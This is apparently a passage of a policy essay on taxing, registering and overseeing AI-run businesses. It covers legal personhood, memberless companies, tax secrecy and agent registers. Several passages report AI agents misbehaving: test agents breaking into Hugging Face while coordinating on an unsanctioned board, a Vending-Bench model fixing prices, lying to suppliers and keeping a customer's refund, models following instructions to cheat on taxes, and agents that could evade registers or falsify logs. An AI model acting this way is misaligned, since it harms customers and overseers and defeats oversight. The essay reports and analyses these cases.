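Legal identity would also bring back the counting problem. A birth certificate identifies one individual, but an AI could make a thousand copies of itself in an afternoon. If each copy counted as an individual with its own tax-free allowance, dividing income among ten copies could eliminate the tax, just as dividing it among ten companies did. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that current AI systems are conscious, but argue that even a conscious one would lack the basis of human personhood, a single subject whose experience continues over time. This objection becomes stronger as more AI works in swarms.

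Brensing argues that uncertainty about consciousness and possible harm is a reason to act early. The precautionary principle, used in environmental policy, supports preventive measures against serious harm before the science is settled. Brensing proposes that the AI work through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company that is under human control and has ultimate liability. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development. In the translation business, the operating company would earn the fees, the holding company would be accountable for them, and the founder could close the operating company if something went wrong.

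Brensing's structure is a cautious corporate design, but precaution doesn't clearly favor personhood. A legislature worried about losing control could invoke the same principle to refuse AI any rights. Whether wrongly granting rights is worse than wrongly refusing them depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. Canceling an operating company is simple in principle, and it will probably stay simple while humans own the holding company and control the servers. It could become much harder once AI-run companies are rich enough to lobby. The powers the structure keeps for humans seem to be its safest part, and they don't require the AI to be a legal person.

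### Companies without owners

Some scholars think an AI could already gain most of the benefits of personhood by running a company with no members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2016 that American law allows this. A founder sets up a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software decides. The founder then transfers the software to the company and resigns as its only member. Under the uniform law that many states have used as a model, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the agreement can override.

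That reading is contested, and no court is known to have upheld such a company. Judges might well refuse to let a founder abandon one this way. Federal tax rules also have no default for this type of company when it has no members. They normally ignore a company with one member and tax its owner, and they normally treat one with several members as a partnership.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's idea seriously and wanted legislatures to prevent it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by algorithms would be most useful to criminals, since a court can't imprison anyone if nobody is in charge. He also doubted that reform in one jurisdiction would be enough, because governments compete for registration fees and such companies could move to wherever the rules were loosest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could require registration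 of any AI that sells to their citizens or buys computing there. This should work for a translation business, which needs lawful customers, but it is less reassuring about crime, LoPucki's main concern.

Brensing suggests that rules requiring companies to disclose their human owners have partly addressed LoPucki's concerns, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal disclosure rule. Wyoming and Tennessee allow companies whose members govern them through software. Because these companies still have members, they set a precedent for management by code but not for a company without owners.

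Argentina may go further and let an AI-run company operate with no shareholders. The government sent its bill to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports. A tax authority might therefore still have someone to collect from. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) nevertheless feared that Argentina would become a laboratory of impunity. The bill had not become law by late September.

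### States that bar AI personhood

Alexander and colleagues found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI as an object. Patent offices and courts in several countries, for example, have refused to accept an AI called DABUS as an inventor. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI personhood in 2024.

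Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, proposed a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would also stop an AI from owning property or managing a company, which Delaware's draft would allow. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the state's plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

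The bans appear to be popular. In a June 2026 poll cited in Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Those answers don't show what voters would think of a company that a human owns and an AI manages.

A ban on AI personhood doesn't clearly prohibit such a company either, because the legal person is the company, not its manager. If a Delaware AI company tried to do business in Utah, a court might have to decide whether the ban applied. The bans also don't affect the ordinary tax on the founder's company. They would mainly obstruct a separate tax on the AI itself, though Congress could probably still define an AI as a taxpayer for federal purposes, regardless of state law. But state law largely determines who can own property,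 so in a state that denied AI that right, the AI would have nothing to pay the tax with.

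## Would registration and tax reporting improve oversight?

If the company is the taxpayer, the state already has some information about every AI-run firm that files honestly. How much that information helps anyone oversee the firm's agent depends on what the return contains, who may read it and how soon it arrives.

### What a tax return leaves out

The translation company would enter $1,000,000 of receipts and $900,000 of deductions on its US corporate return, name its largest shareholders and pick a code for its line of business. The code is the same for human and AI translation. The return doesn't list customers or suppliers, and American payers generally don't have to report payments to companies, so the tax authority may never learn which cloud host received the $600,000 for computing.

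An overseer of AI has different questions, and the answers are mostly kept elsewhere.

| Question | In the tax return? | Where the answer is more likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the business? | Large shareholders only | A register of beneficial owners |
| Which model is running? | No | The host's or developer's records |
| What may the agent do? | No | The agent's instructions and permissions |
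| Who can stop it? | Only a hint, from whoever signs the return | A register of agents, if it asks |
| What went wrong? | Only as a cost, such as damages paid | The agent's activity logs |

The return also arrives late. A company that uses the calendar year must file by April 15 of the following year and can get a six-month extension. If the agent ruined a contract in January 2026, the damages might first appear in a return filed in October 2027.

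In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Investigators needed those messages to understand the attack, and OpenAI's 2026 tax return will not contain records of that kind. Nobody needed the return to identify the agents' owner either, because OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

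Tax data would be more useful for finding AI-run firms than for judging their agents. A company with $1,000,000 of revenue, no wages and a large computing bill is a plausible candidate, and an inspector could then ask for its agent's logs. Missing wages alone would be a weak clue, since around 30 million American businesses have no employees. The tax authority could also ask companies directly whether an AI makes most of their operating decisions, much as the first page of the US individual return has included a question about cryptocurrency since 2020. The answer might be more useful to a safety regulator than the rest of the return, and anyone who lied would risk a perjury charge.

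### Who may read the return

Under current US law, a safety regulator couldn't see what an AI-run firm reported on its tax return. Section 6103 of the tax code keeps returns and nearly everything else the IRS knows about a taxpayer confidential unless an exception applies. Congress wrote the present version in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax records against its opponents. An official who willfully leaks a return can go to prison for up to five years. The exceptions cover state tax officials, some congressional committees, statistical agencies and others, but not an AI regulator.

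Federal prosecutors investigating a crime unrelated to tax can get a tax return if a judge approves. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a specific crime was committed and that the return may be relevant, and the information must not be reasonably available elsewhere. The IRS can also warn law enforcement about an imminent danger of death or injury. Neither rule covers a routine inspection of an AI translation agent.

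Congress could add an exception to the rules that keep tax returns confidential. A regulator could also license only companies that agree to share their returns, since taxpayers may authorize the IRS to show their returns to others, as mortgage borrowers routinely do. But a regulator that can license an agent could just require the company to answer its questions directly, including questions that aren't on a tax form.

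Secrecy also protects the quality of tax records. In 2025 the IRS gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and in November a federal judge ruled that this had broken the secrecy law. Immigrants who expect the IRS to pass on their addresses have a reason not to file. Likewise, a founder who expects a tax return to trigger a safety inspection has a reason to describe the agent as ordinary software. Sharing tax data could therefore leave the state with less revenue and worse information.

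### The 1909 tax and its publicity rule

Marjorie Kornhauser, a tax scholar, shows in *Corporate Regulation and the Origins of the Corporate Income Tax* (1990) that Congress's 1909 corporate tax was partly a way to regulate big business by exposing it to public view. The tax was only 1% of profit above $5,000, so the translation business would have owed $950. President Taft told Congress that knowing companies' real transactions and profits would be "a long step toward that supervisory control of corporations" that might prevent abuses of power. The act made companies' tax returns public records.

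Businesses objected that competitors would read their tax returns, and within a year Congress restricted access. From June 1910, people could inspect a return only if the President ordered it, under Treasury rules. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1911 and rejected the objection to public inspection, so the publicity rule had ended because of political opposition, not because it was unconstitutional. Similarly, in 1934 Congress required taxpayers to file a pink slip with their income and tax for public inspection, then repealed the requirement in 1935 before the public saw any slips.

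Both times, Congress kept the tax and dropped the publicity requirement. Investors eventually got regular disclosure through the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which specified what companies had to reveal, and a new agency that reviewed the filings. Two episodes can't prove much, but they suggest that disclosure required by a tax law is easily lost, because lawmakers can drop it and still collect the revenue. Britain separates disclosure from taxation, so companies file accounts on a public register while their tax returns stay secret.

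### A firearms register without a tax

The National Firearms Act of 1934 went much further than requiring accounts. It put a $200 tax on making or transferring certain weapons, including machine guns, short-barreled rifles and silencers, and required their owners to register them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas describes the system in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. The register lists each weapon with the name and address of the person entitled to possess it. A buyer must provide fingerprints and a photograph and wait for federal approval, and anyone who breaks the rules can face ten years in prison. A tax law for AI could presumably require similar information before an agent starts work, such as the model it runs on and the name of someone who can shut it down.

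The tax was meant to make these weapons too expensive for most buyers. It was set at $200 in 1934, roughly $5,000 in today's money. Congress never raised the amount, so inflation removed about 96% of the burden, but the register continued as before. Registration can therefore continue after the tax has lost most of its effect on price.

Registration may not outlast the tax. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to $0 for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and a group of miscellaneous weapons, but left the registration rules in place. Gun owners, manufacturers and 15 states sued. On August 5, 2026, the court ruled that Congress had based the rules only on its power to tax, and that this power could not support them for weapons that no longer produce any revenue. Dealers and manufacturers still pay a yearly tax of $500 or $1,000, and the government argued that this tax could support registration.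 The court rejected that argument, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026).

The court's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. The Justice Department missed the deadline to ask for a stay (Lickenbrock (2026), *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*), and by October 2 it had confirmed that it would not appeal (Hutchison (2026), *Trump DOJ confirms it will not appeal historic ruling ending red tape*). But on October 9 the federal firearms agency stopped enforcing the disputed registration and approval rules nationwide, according to The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026).

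The legal question isn't settled, because one district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts and a similar case is pending in Missouri. Georgetown Law's *Brown v. ATF Amicus Missouri* (2026), a brief in that case, argues that the rules remain valid under both Congress's power to tax and its power to regulate interstate commerce.

This matters for Avi-Yonah and colleagues, who would ideally like their tax on AI to raise nothing. If it raised nothing because Congress had set the rate at zero, a register that depended on the tax would be open to the same challenge. The register would be easier to defend if the tax raised nothing because every AI had become harmless, since officials would need the records to know that no AI owed anything. Congress could avoid most of the risk by invoking its power over commerce in the statute, because an agent that sells translations online, for example, rarely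 operates within one state.

### The human behind the number

The IRS already requires companies to name a human when they apply for an employer identification number, the taxpayer number that companies use even if they have no employees. The applicant must name a "responsible party" who controls the company and its money, and since 2019 this party must be an individual, except for government bodies. Neither an AI nor another company can fill the role, so even a Delaware AI company owned by a second company would have to name a human further up. The company must report a new responsible party within 60 days. The IRS also issues only one number per responsible party per day. A founder could still get numbers for ten companies in ten days, but all ten would be linked to the same name.

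This rule works well for tax but is a weak safeguard. The IRS largely accepts what the applicant reports without checking it, section 6103 keeps the name confidential, and the person named may control the bank account without knowing how to stop the agent.

The Corporate Transparency Act briefly gave investigators a better source of ownership information. From January 2024 it required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. A company had to give the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The reports were not public, but police and regulators could use them without going through the tax authority. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which made up more than 99% of those covered. Foreign companies registered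 to do business in a state still have to report, but they don't have to name American owners.

A federal appeals court upheld the act behind the ownership register in December 2025 as a regulation of commerce. Despite this legal basis, the register lost nearly all its entries because the officials in charge no longer wanted them. The firearms register lost its legal basis because Congress had tied it to a tax. An AI register would need both a sound legal basis and continued political support.

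### Registers for agents

None of this identifies the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that markets depend on legal identity more than people notice. The Qin imposed surnames on their subjects partly to tax them, and an American company has to register before it can sue in a state's courts. Agents have no equivalent, so a customer who makes a deal with one may not know whom to enforce it against.

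Two recent designs would fill the gap without a tax. The first is the AI AGENT Act, which Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released as a draft in June 2026 and introduced in July. The bill is now before the Senate Commerce Committee, but the terms below come from the draft (Office of Senator Warner, *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the second, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), and also describes a register that the European Union has created for high-risk AI.

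| Register | Who must register | What they disclose | What happens to the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh's suggestion | Possibly every agent that makes contracts or other transactions | A human or organization accountable for all its acts | Left open |
| Draft AI AGENT Act | Anyone who offers an agent that acts for users on very large platforms, or who runs one for themselves | Probably their own statement that they meet the act's duties | Platforms may refuse the agent |
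| AULA | Every agent whose acts have real consequences | The legal person behind the agent, and any change of owner or legal status | Registered businesses refuse to deal with the agent |
| EU database | Providers of listed high-risk systems | The system and its provider | The provider may not put the system on the market |

Warner's bill is mainly about competition. It would require platforms with more than 50 million American users to let people send agents in their place, provided the agents' providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Providers might register by vouching for themselves, after which the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents broke the rules. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions for their users, who could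 have the records deleted. The FTC would not receive these records automatically. The translation agent would need to be registered if it used a large platform on the company's behalf, but probably not if it only sold translations from its own website.

AULA would cover the translation agent wherever it worked. The founder would register it, and the agent would carry a digital credential that other businesses' software could check against the register before dealing with it. A copy would get an entry under the original and could never have wider powers. An agent with no clear owner couldn't register, so every participating bank, host and customer would turn it away. An agent that lost its owner later would lose its authority when its credential expired. Fagan would instead have somebody capture an ownerless AI and pay the tax.

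Under AULA, each business would keep the history of its agents' actions in a private log, not in the public register. The log's entries would be linked so that nobody could alter one unnoticed. Blycha and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because an action the agent never logs leaves no gap. Every action has to pass through a checkpoint outside the agent that records it first. Hadfield and Koh also worry that agents could erase or falsify their records. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their histories. One reason may be that a player that cheats and then wipes its record looks like a newcomer, so partners come to distrust newcomers too.

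Nobody knows whether AULA would reduce harm. Simulations comparing it with present controls are still running. The activity passport that Syed and colleagues propose would record more about each agent than AULA's public register, but it has not been tested either.

Governments have so far mostly registered AI systems or their own tools. Vietnam's AI law came into force on March 1, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including registration requirement enters into force* classes it as a business registration requirement for AI development. Providers must notify the science ministry about medium- and high-risk systems. This duty covers the system a developer offers, not each agent a business runs on it. Singapore's government is building a register of the owners and activities of the AI agents its 150,000 public officers use, according to The Star's *Singapore to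 create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). This kind of register is the easiest to enforce because the government employs the people who use the agents.

### What a tax could add

A register needs a reason for people to join, and tax law can supply one. In 1982 Congress wanted companies to stop issuing bearer bonds, which belong to whoever holds the paper, so it denied issuers the deduction for interest on most bonds that weren't in registered form. It could similarly deny the deduction for running an unregistered agent. The translation company would then pay tax on $700,000 instead of $100,000, and its bill would rise from $21,000 to

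0.21 × $700,000 = $147,000,

which is more than its whole profit. The company would also put its register number on its return every year, so that an abandoned or outdated entry would come to light.

This would work on profitable firms that file returns. It would have little effect on a firm with large losses and none on an ownerless agent that never files. The IRS wouldn't need to understand AI, since officials would only have to check whether a number was valid.

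Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, would attract registrants with legal protection instead. As Blycha and colleagues describe his plan, a basic entry would give an agent an identifier. A standard entry would also record the agent's purpose, who is responsible for it, which data it can use and how autonomous it is, and would give the deployer some protection in return. Full registration would add a bond that could pay for harm. Liability protection would appeal to loss-making firms too, but if it were too generous, some victims would go uncompensated.

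### If only honest people register

A register can help even though somebody who builds an agent to steal won't register it truthfully, if at all. When legitimate agents are registered, the unregistered ones are fewer and look more suspicious.

Suppose there are 100,000 agents and 1% of them are harmful. If 95% of the harmless agents register but only 10% of the harmful ones do, 5,850 agents remain unregistered, of which 900 are harmful. An unregistered agent then has a 15% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for agents overall, and an investigator has far fewer to check. If only half of the harmless agents register, that chance falls to 1.8%. The register's value as a filter therefore depends mainly on whether honest people join, which is a reason to keep the burden of registering low.

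Registration also works as a filter only if someone detects the unregistered agents. Warner's draft allows platforms to refuse these agents but doesn't require them to. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. An agent trying to avoid oversight would presumably use this method. Blycha and colleagues concede that a participant with enough resources and motivation can also stay outside their system, although they report that leading banks have already begun to block other businesses' agents from customer accounts.

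The objection also concerns deliberate wrongdoing, but much of the danger from agents comes from accidents caused by people who would register. OpenAI is very easy to identify, and a register wouldn't have stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face, since they broke in through security flaws instead of asking for access. But if the owner had been less prominent or slower to come forward, an identifier in the agents' traffic could have saved investigators days.

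Registration also raises a legal problem when it would require people to reveal their own crimes. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned Miles Haynes's conviction for possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime, which the Constitution protects people from having to do. Congress then rewrote the firearms act so that makers and sellers registered the guns and prosecutors couldn't use a registration as evidence of an earlier offense. An individual whose agent had already broken the law might use Haynes's defense, but a company couldn't because it doesn't have this constitutional protection. Registering agents before they start work, as AULA recommends, mostly avoids the problem.

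Customers' false confidence in a register may be a bigger risk than false entries in it. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Warner's office, describes a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents". A provider that had only vouched for itself might be listed for months before anyone checked its claims. Customers would be safer if the register identified who was responsible for an agent and gave no assurance about the agent's quality.

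### Small firms and privacy

FinCEN estimated that a simple company would spend about $85 on its first ownership report. The translation business could easily afford that, but the first-year cost across all companies was an estimated $22.7 billion, and opponents of the act emphasized the burden on small firms.

An agent register could cost far more if it required an entry for every copy of an agent. The translation business may start a new copy for each of its 10,000 documents. At even $1 an entry, registering every copy would take a tenth of its profit, while registering the agent once and logging the copies automatically would cost almost nothing. It would be better to exempt agents with limited powers, such as those that can't spend money or change anything outside their owner's systems, than to exempt small firms altogether, because a small firm's agent can have access to a large client's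 computers.

Individuals have more reason to worry about registration. Warner's draft counts a user who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so someone whose home-made agent posts on social media through a platform's official interface would have to register with a federal agency. Exempting personal agents from this requirement would reduce oversight only slightly, since the platform already knows whose account it is.

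Public registers of owners face legal limits in some places. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, because it interfered too much with privacy. AULA would work more like a car's license plate. Anyone could look up an agent, but only the registrar would hold the owner's name and would release it as the law allowed. A business dealing with the agent would learn who was responsible from the agent's credential.

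The public register should probably leave out some of what an overseer most wants to know, such as which model each firm's agent runs on. Otherwise, a hacker who found a flaw in one model could look up every firm that used it.

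## Could AI agents and their owners avoid the tax?

Even when officials know who owns an AI-run firm, they still have to collect tax from it. The firm might arrange its affairs to legally owe very little, which is avoidance, or hide what it owes, which is evasion and usually a crime. Both reduce revenue, but evasion does much more damage to oversight.

### Avoidance leaves a record

The founder of the translation business could set up a second company in a country with no corporate tax and transfer the translation software to it. If the new company charged the business $90,000 a year to use the software, the business's profit would fall from $100,000 to $10,000 and its tax from $21,000 to $2,100. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody else sells this software, so an auditor would struggle to prove that $90,000 was too much. Many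 countries limit the saving by taxing such transfers, or by taxing owners on some of their foreign companies' profits. Without moving anything abroad, the business could also spend its whole surplus on computers and usually deduct the cost at once.

Large companies do most of this planning today because good advice is expensive. A business that would save $18,900 won't pay lawyers and accountants $50,000 a year to run such an arrangement, but it probably would pay $500 for an AI to do the same work. Bogenschneider (2020), in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, expected advanced AI to become at least as good as humans at arranging a firm's affairs to reduce its taxable profit.

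A firm that avoids tax lawfully still files a return, names a responsible human and keeps accounts, so the state still has that information. But the state loses $18,900 in tax and most of its influence over the firm's conduct. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the most a bad harm score could add to the bill falls from $20,000 to $2,000.

Evasion also deprives officials of information they would otherwise get from the tax return. A founder who leaves $60,000 of sales off the return, or names a stranger as the owner, gives officials a false picture of the business, and they may not realize it is false.

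### Where an AI earns its money

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office, a branch or a factory. The translation company could sell $400,000 of work to German clients each year and owe no German profit tax.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues point out that an AI's programmers, owner and servers may be in three different countries, and its users in many more. A server that a company owns can count as a permanent establishment, but rented cloud space normally doesn't, and an agent could move to a data center in another country overnight. Many US states used to divide a company's profit by the location of its payroll, property and sales. An AI-run firm with no employees and only rented computers has no payroll or property anywhere, so its profit could be divided only by the location of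 its sales.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues would give the right to tax an AI's profit to the countries where its users live. Users are unlikely to move abroad to lower an AI's tax bill, and the revenue from a tax meant to reduce harm to users would go to the country where the harm occurs.

Carvalho, whose definition of autonomous AI they adapted, would first look for the AI's main place of business. He writes in Wolters Kluwer that an AI that runs a single factory would be resident where the factory is, even if its servers are abroad. An AI with no such place would be resident in a fictional "single virtual jurisdiction", and the countries where it earned money would tax it under common rules. He concedes that governments might tax such an AI more heavily than an ordinary foreign company, and might tax its revenue. A 10% tax on revenue would take the translation business's entire profit.

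Governments have some experience taxing by user location. After they failed to agree on a common rule for digital businesses, as many as fifteen OECD countries adopted digital services taxes, according to Avi-Yonah and colleagues. These usually charge large technology companies 2% or 3% of the revenue they earn from local users. Britain's tax raised £358 million in its first year from only eighteen corporate groups, so officials can collect such a tax from well-known companies. Amazon and Google passed part of the cost on to customers. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to British advertising bills.

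France's digital services tax applies only to groups with worldwide digital revenue above €750 million, which excludes nearly every AI-run firm. If France dropped the threshold, the translation business would owe 3% of its French revenue. If all $1,000,000 of its revenue were French, it would owe $30,000, or 30% of its profit. A business with the same revenue would owe the same amount even if it were losing money.

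The United States has treated these taxes as an attack on its companies. In June 2025, Canada abandoned its tax the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with Washington.

The OECD's Pillar One was meant to replace digital services taxes with a shared rule. The countries where a very large company has users could tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. A company with €30 billion of revenue and €6 billion of profit would have €3 billion of excess profit, and those countries could tax €750 million of it between them. The translation company's profit is exactly 10% of its revenue, so it would have no excess profit even if it were large enough for the rule to apply. The treaty cannot take effect without the United States, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force there.

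Avi-Yonah and colleagues would reuse Pillar One's definitions of where users are. These definitions work even when a service is free to users and funded by advertisers in another country, and a legislature could copy them without the treaty. Avi-Yonah and colleagues also hope that if the United States taxed AI, other countries would follow, as they did with earlier American tax rules. That is possible, but the US government's response to digital services taxes suggests it would object if those countries taxed American AI first.

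Value-added tax is a more encouraging precedent for small firms. The European Union requires foreign sellers of digital services to charge consumers the VAT of the consumer's country. Sellers work out where a consumer is from evidence such as a billing address and an IP address, and can file a single return for the whole EU. This works for sellers who want to trade openly in Europe, but a European tax office has little power over a foreign agent that ignores the rule and has no assets there.

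### Would an advanced AI choose to pay?

Bogenschneider asks what would happen if the AI, not its owner, decided how much tax to pay. Multinational companies pay more tax than the law and the threat of audits seem to require, and tax scholars attribute the difference to social norms. An AI might get its norms from its developer or the internet, or it might have none and cut its tax to zero, legally or illegally.

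He is still optimistic, partly because he thinks AI systems would prefer income taxes with high rates, which make deductions for reinvestment worth more. He notes that businesses invest heavily in high-tax places such as New York and London rather than in Caribbean tax havens. But New York and London also have customers, skilled workers and reliable courts.

Deducting the price of a machine immediately doesn't make a high tax rate attractive to an AI. The deduction only offsets the later tax on what the machine earns, so the AI's return on its own money is the same at a 50% rate as with no tax. At 50%, the AI also loses half of anything it takes out of the business to spend on something else.

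His other reason is that advanced AIs might coordinate, because they would all lose if governments ran out of money. Human taxpayers could reason the same way, but each knows that their own payment makes almost no difference. The argument is stronger for AI if many copies of one model make the same decision. A million businesses like the translation company would together owe $21 billion, which is enough to affect a government's budget.

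Identical decisions could also spread mistakes. If a popular model wrongly classified an expense as deductible, the error could appear on a million returns in the same year. But the developer could correct the model once for all of them, which is impossible with a million human taxpayers.

In practice a human owner usually gives an AI agent its instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which people could gain money by misreporting, including a tax game in which players owed tax on the income reported for them. People cheated more when they could give an AI a vague goal, such as maximizing profit, without having to tell it to lie. The AI models also followed instructions to cheat more often than human helpers did. An explicit ban on cheating at the task worked better than general reminders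 to be ethical. The models tested are now several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Simulated businesses show how an agent behaves over a longer period. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email and paying a $2 daily fee. Early models behaved erratically, and one Claude model decided to close the business, then tried to report a financial crime to the FBI when the simulation kept charging the fee.

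By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was ending a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so its behavior with real customers is harder to predict. In Andon Labs' later trial with real businesses, some models filled in sign-up forms more honestly than others, so models may also differ in their honesty on tax returns.

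Keeping a customer's refund is similar to keeping money owed to the state, but an agent might be more careful with a tax authority that can audit it. Researchers could test this by having agents run a business for a year and then file its tax return, with only some customers reporting their payments to the authority.

Owners could also fail to report a taxable gain because they didn't know their agent had triggered it. dTax's *AI Agents & Crypto Taxes*, a software vendor's guide, warns that an agent told to keep fees low might move cryptocurrency in a way that triggers a large taxable gain.

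### A sale with nobody to tax

The hardest case for a tax authority is a "fully autonomous AI transaction", in which AI agents sell a business they built. The agents were created by other agents, with no traceable human author. The buyer pays in cryptocurrency, into a wallet that no bank or exchange holds.

Tax law fails in three ways here. The AI agent making the sale isn't a legal person, so there is no taxpayer. It has no residence or permanent establishment, so no country clearly has the right to tax it, a problem Carvalho calls "powerlessness to tax". Income tax also relies on taxpayers to declare what they earned, and here nobody does. Fixing only one of these problems isn't enough. A legislature that made agents legal persons would still have to settle which country could tax them and get them to file.

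This argument shows that the rules have a gap, but not that such sales are likely. A seller that isn't a legal person can't give the buyer good title to a business, and few people would pay $500,000 for something a court might say they don't own. Agents could get around this by selling through a company, but then there would be a legal person to tax.

A state could collect the tax through an AI agent's buyers, since most of them have a name, a country and a bank account. The United States already does this when foreigners sell American real estate. The buyer must generally withhold 15% of the price and send it to the IRS, which comes to $75,000 on a $500,000 sale. Under a similar rule for AI sellers, the buyer would file the form, and officials wouldn't have to decide what the seller is or where it is based. The rule would work whenever the state could enforce it against the buyer.

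### Income that somebody else reports

People are much more honest about income that someone else has already reported. The figures below come from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) and are based on audits of individuals' returns for 2014 to 2016.

| Income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Others report most of it but don't withhold | 6% |
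| Others report little or none of it, as with many sole traders | 55% |

The IRS projected that Americans and their companies failed to pay $696 billion of tax on time for 2022, about 15% of what they owed, and that it would never collect $606 billion of that. Sole traders outside farming accounted for $117 billion of the unpaid tax, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. These are still the latest official figures because the IRS has delayed the update due in fall 2025, according to Johnson, its former data chief, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The projections assume that people still behave as they did a decade ago and don't fully cover digital assets, so we can't tell from them whether AI agents have changed how much tax goes unpaid.

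A Danish experiment produced the same pattern. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. Whether anyone else had reported the income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as age and sex. Letters threatening an audit also made people report more income.

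If AI-run firms are like other businesses, collecting tax from them depends more on who else reports their income than on whether the agent is honest. Card processors report a merchant's total receipts to the tax authority, even if the merchant is a company, so an AI-run translation business that customers pay by card can't easily hide that revenue.

The translation company could still exaggerate its costs. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than third-party records implied. Firms that corrected their returns added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added, so they owed hardly any more tax. The translation company could likewise offset $50,000 of newly reported sales by claiming that its $600,000 computing bill was $650,000. Requiring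 cloud hosts to report what each business paid them would prevent that, and could also help officials find an AI-run firm that had never filed a return.

### Payment in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency makes it easier to be paid without a bank, and owners often leave it off their tax returns. Meling, Mogstad and Vestre (2024), in *Crypto Tax Evasion*, linked Norwegians' trading records to their returns. They found that 88% of owners failed to declare their holdings, according to a summary from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago. IFC Review's *Crypto Assets and the Tax Compliance Challenge* gives a separate estimate of 60%, based on customer records from Celsius, a crypto lender that went bankrupt.

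Reporting by exchanges seems to have helped little. BFI notes that even on Norwegian exchanges that shared identifiable data with the tax authority, 80% of investors declared nothing. Employers' wage reports work partly because the authority routinely checks them against employees' returns, so data that officials hold but don't check won't have the same effect.

Most of these investors owed little, so Meling and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to be cheap or well targeted to be worth its cost. An AI-run firm that owed $21,000 would be a much better target than someone with a small gain on bitcoin. Lourdesamy (2025), in *Norway Sees 30% Surge in Crypto Declarations as Tax Push Pays Off*, reports that more than 73,000 Norwegians declared cryptocurrency for 2024, 30% more than the year before. That was before new reporting duties for exchanges began in 2026.

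American exchanges and other brokers that hold customers' cryptocurrency must report to the IRS the proceeds of sales made since the start of 2025. Congress repealed a rule that would have extended this duty to decentralized platforms, where people trade through software without handing over their assets. Coincub points out that when an agent earns money on such a platform, nobody has to send the IRS a form, so whoever deployed the agent is responsible for reporting the income.

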